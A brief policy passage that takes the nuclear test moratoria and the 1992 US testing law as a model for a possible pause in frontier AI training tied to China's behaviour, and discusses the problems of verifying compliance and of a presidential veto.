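The nuclear test moratoria are the nearest model for a pause in frontier training. They suggest that two rivals can stop something valuable without a treaty, but that the arrangement may last only until one of them is ready to resume. The law Congress passed in 1992 shows one way to deal with that risk. It paused testing for nine months, then allowed a small number of tests, and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. Congress could tie a pause in AI training to China's behaviour in the same way, provided someone could tell whether China was keeping to it. Trump would probably veto such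 a law on its own, so its supporters would have to attach it to a bill he wanted, as supporters of the 1992 law did.
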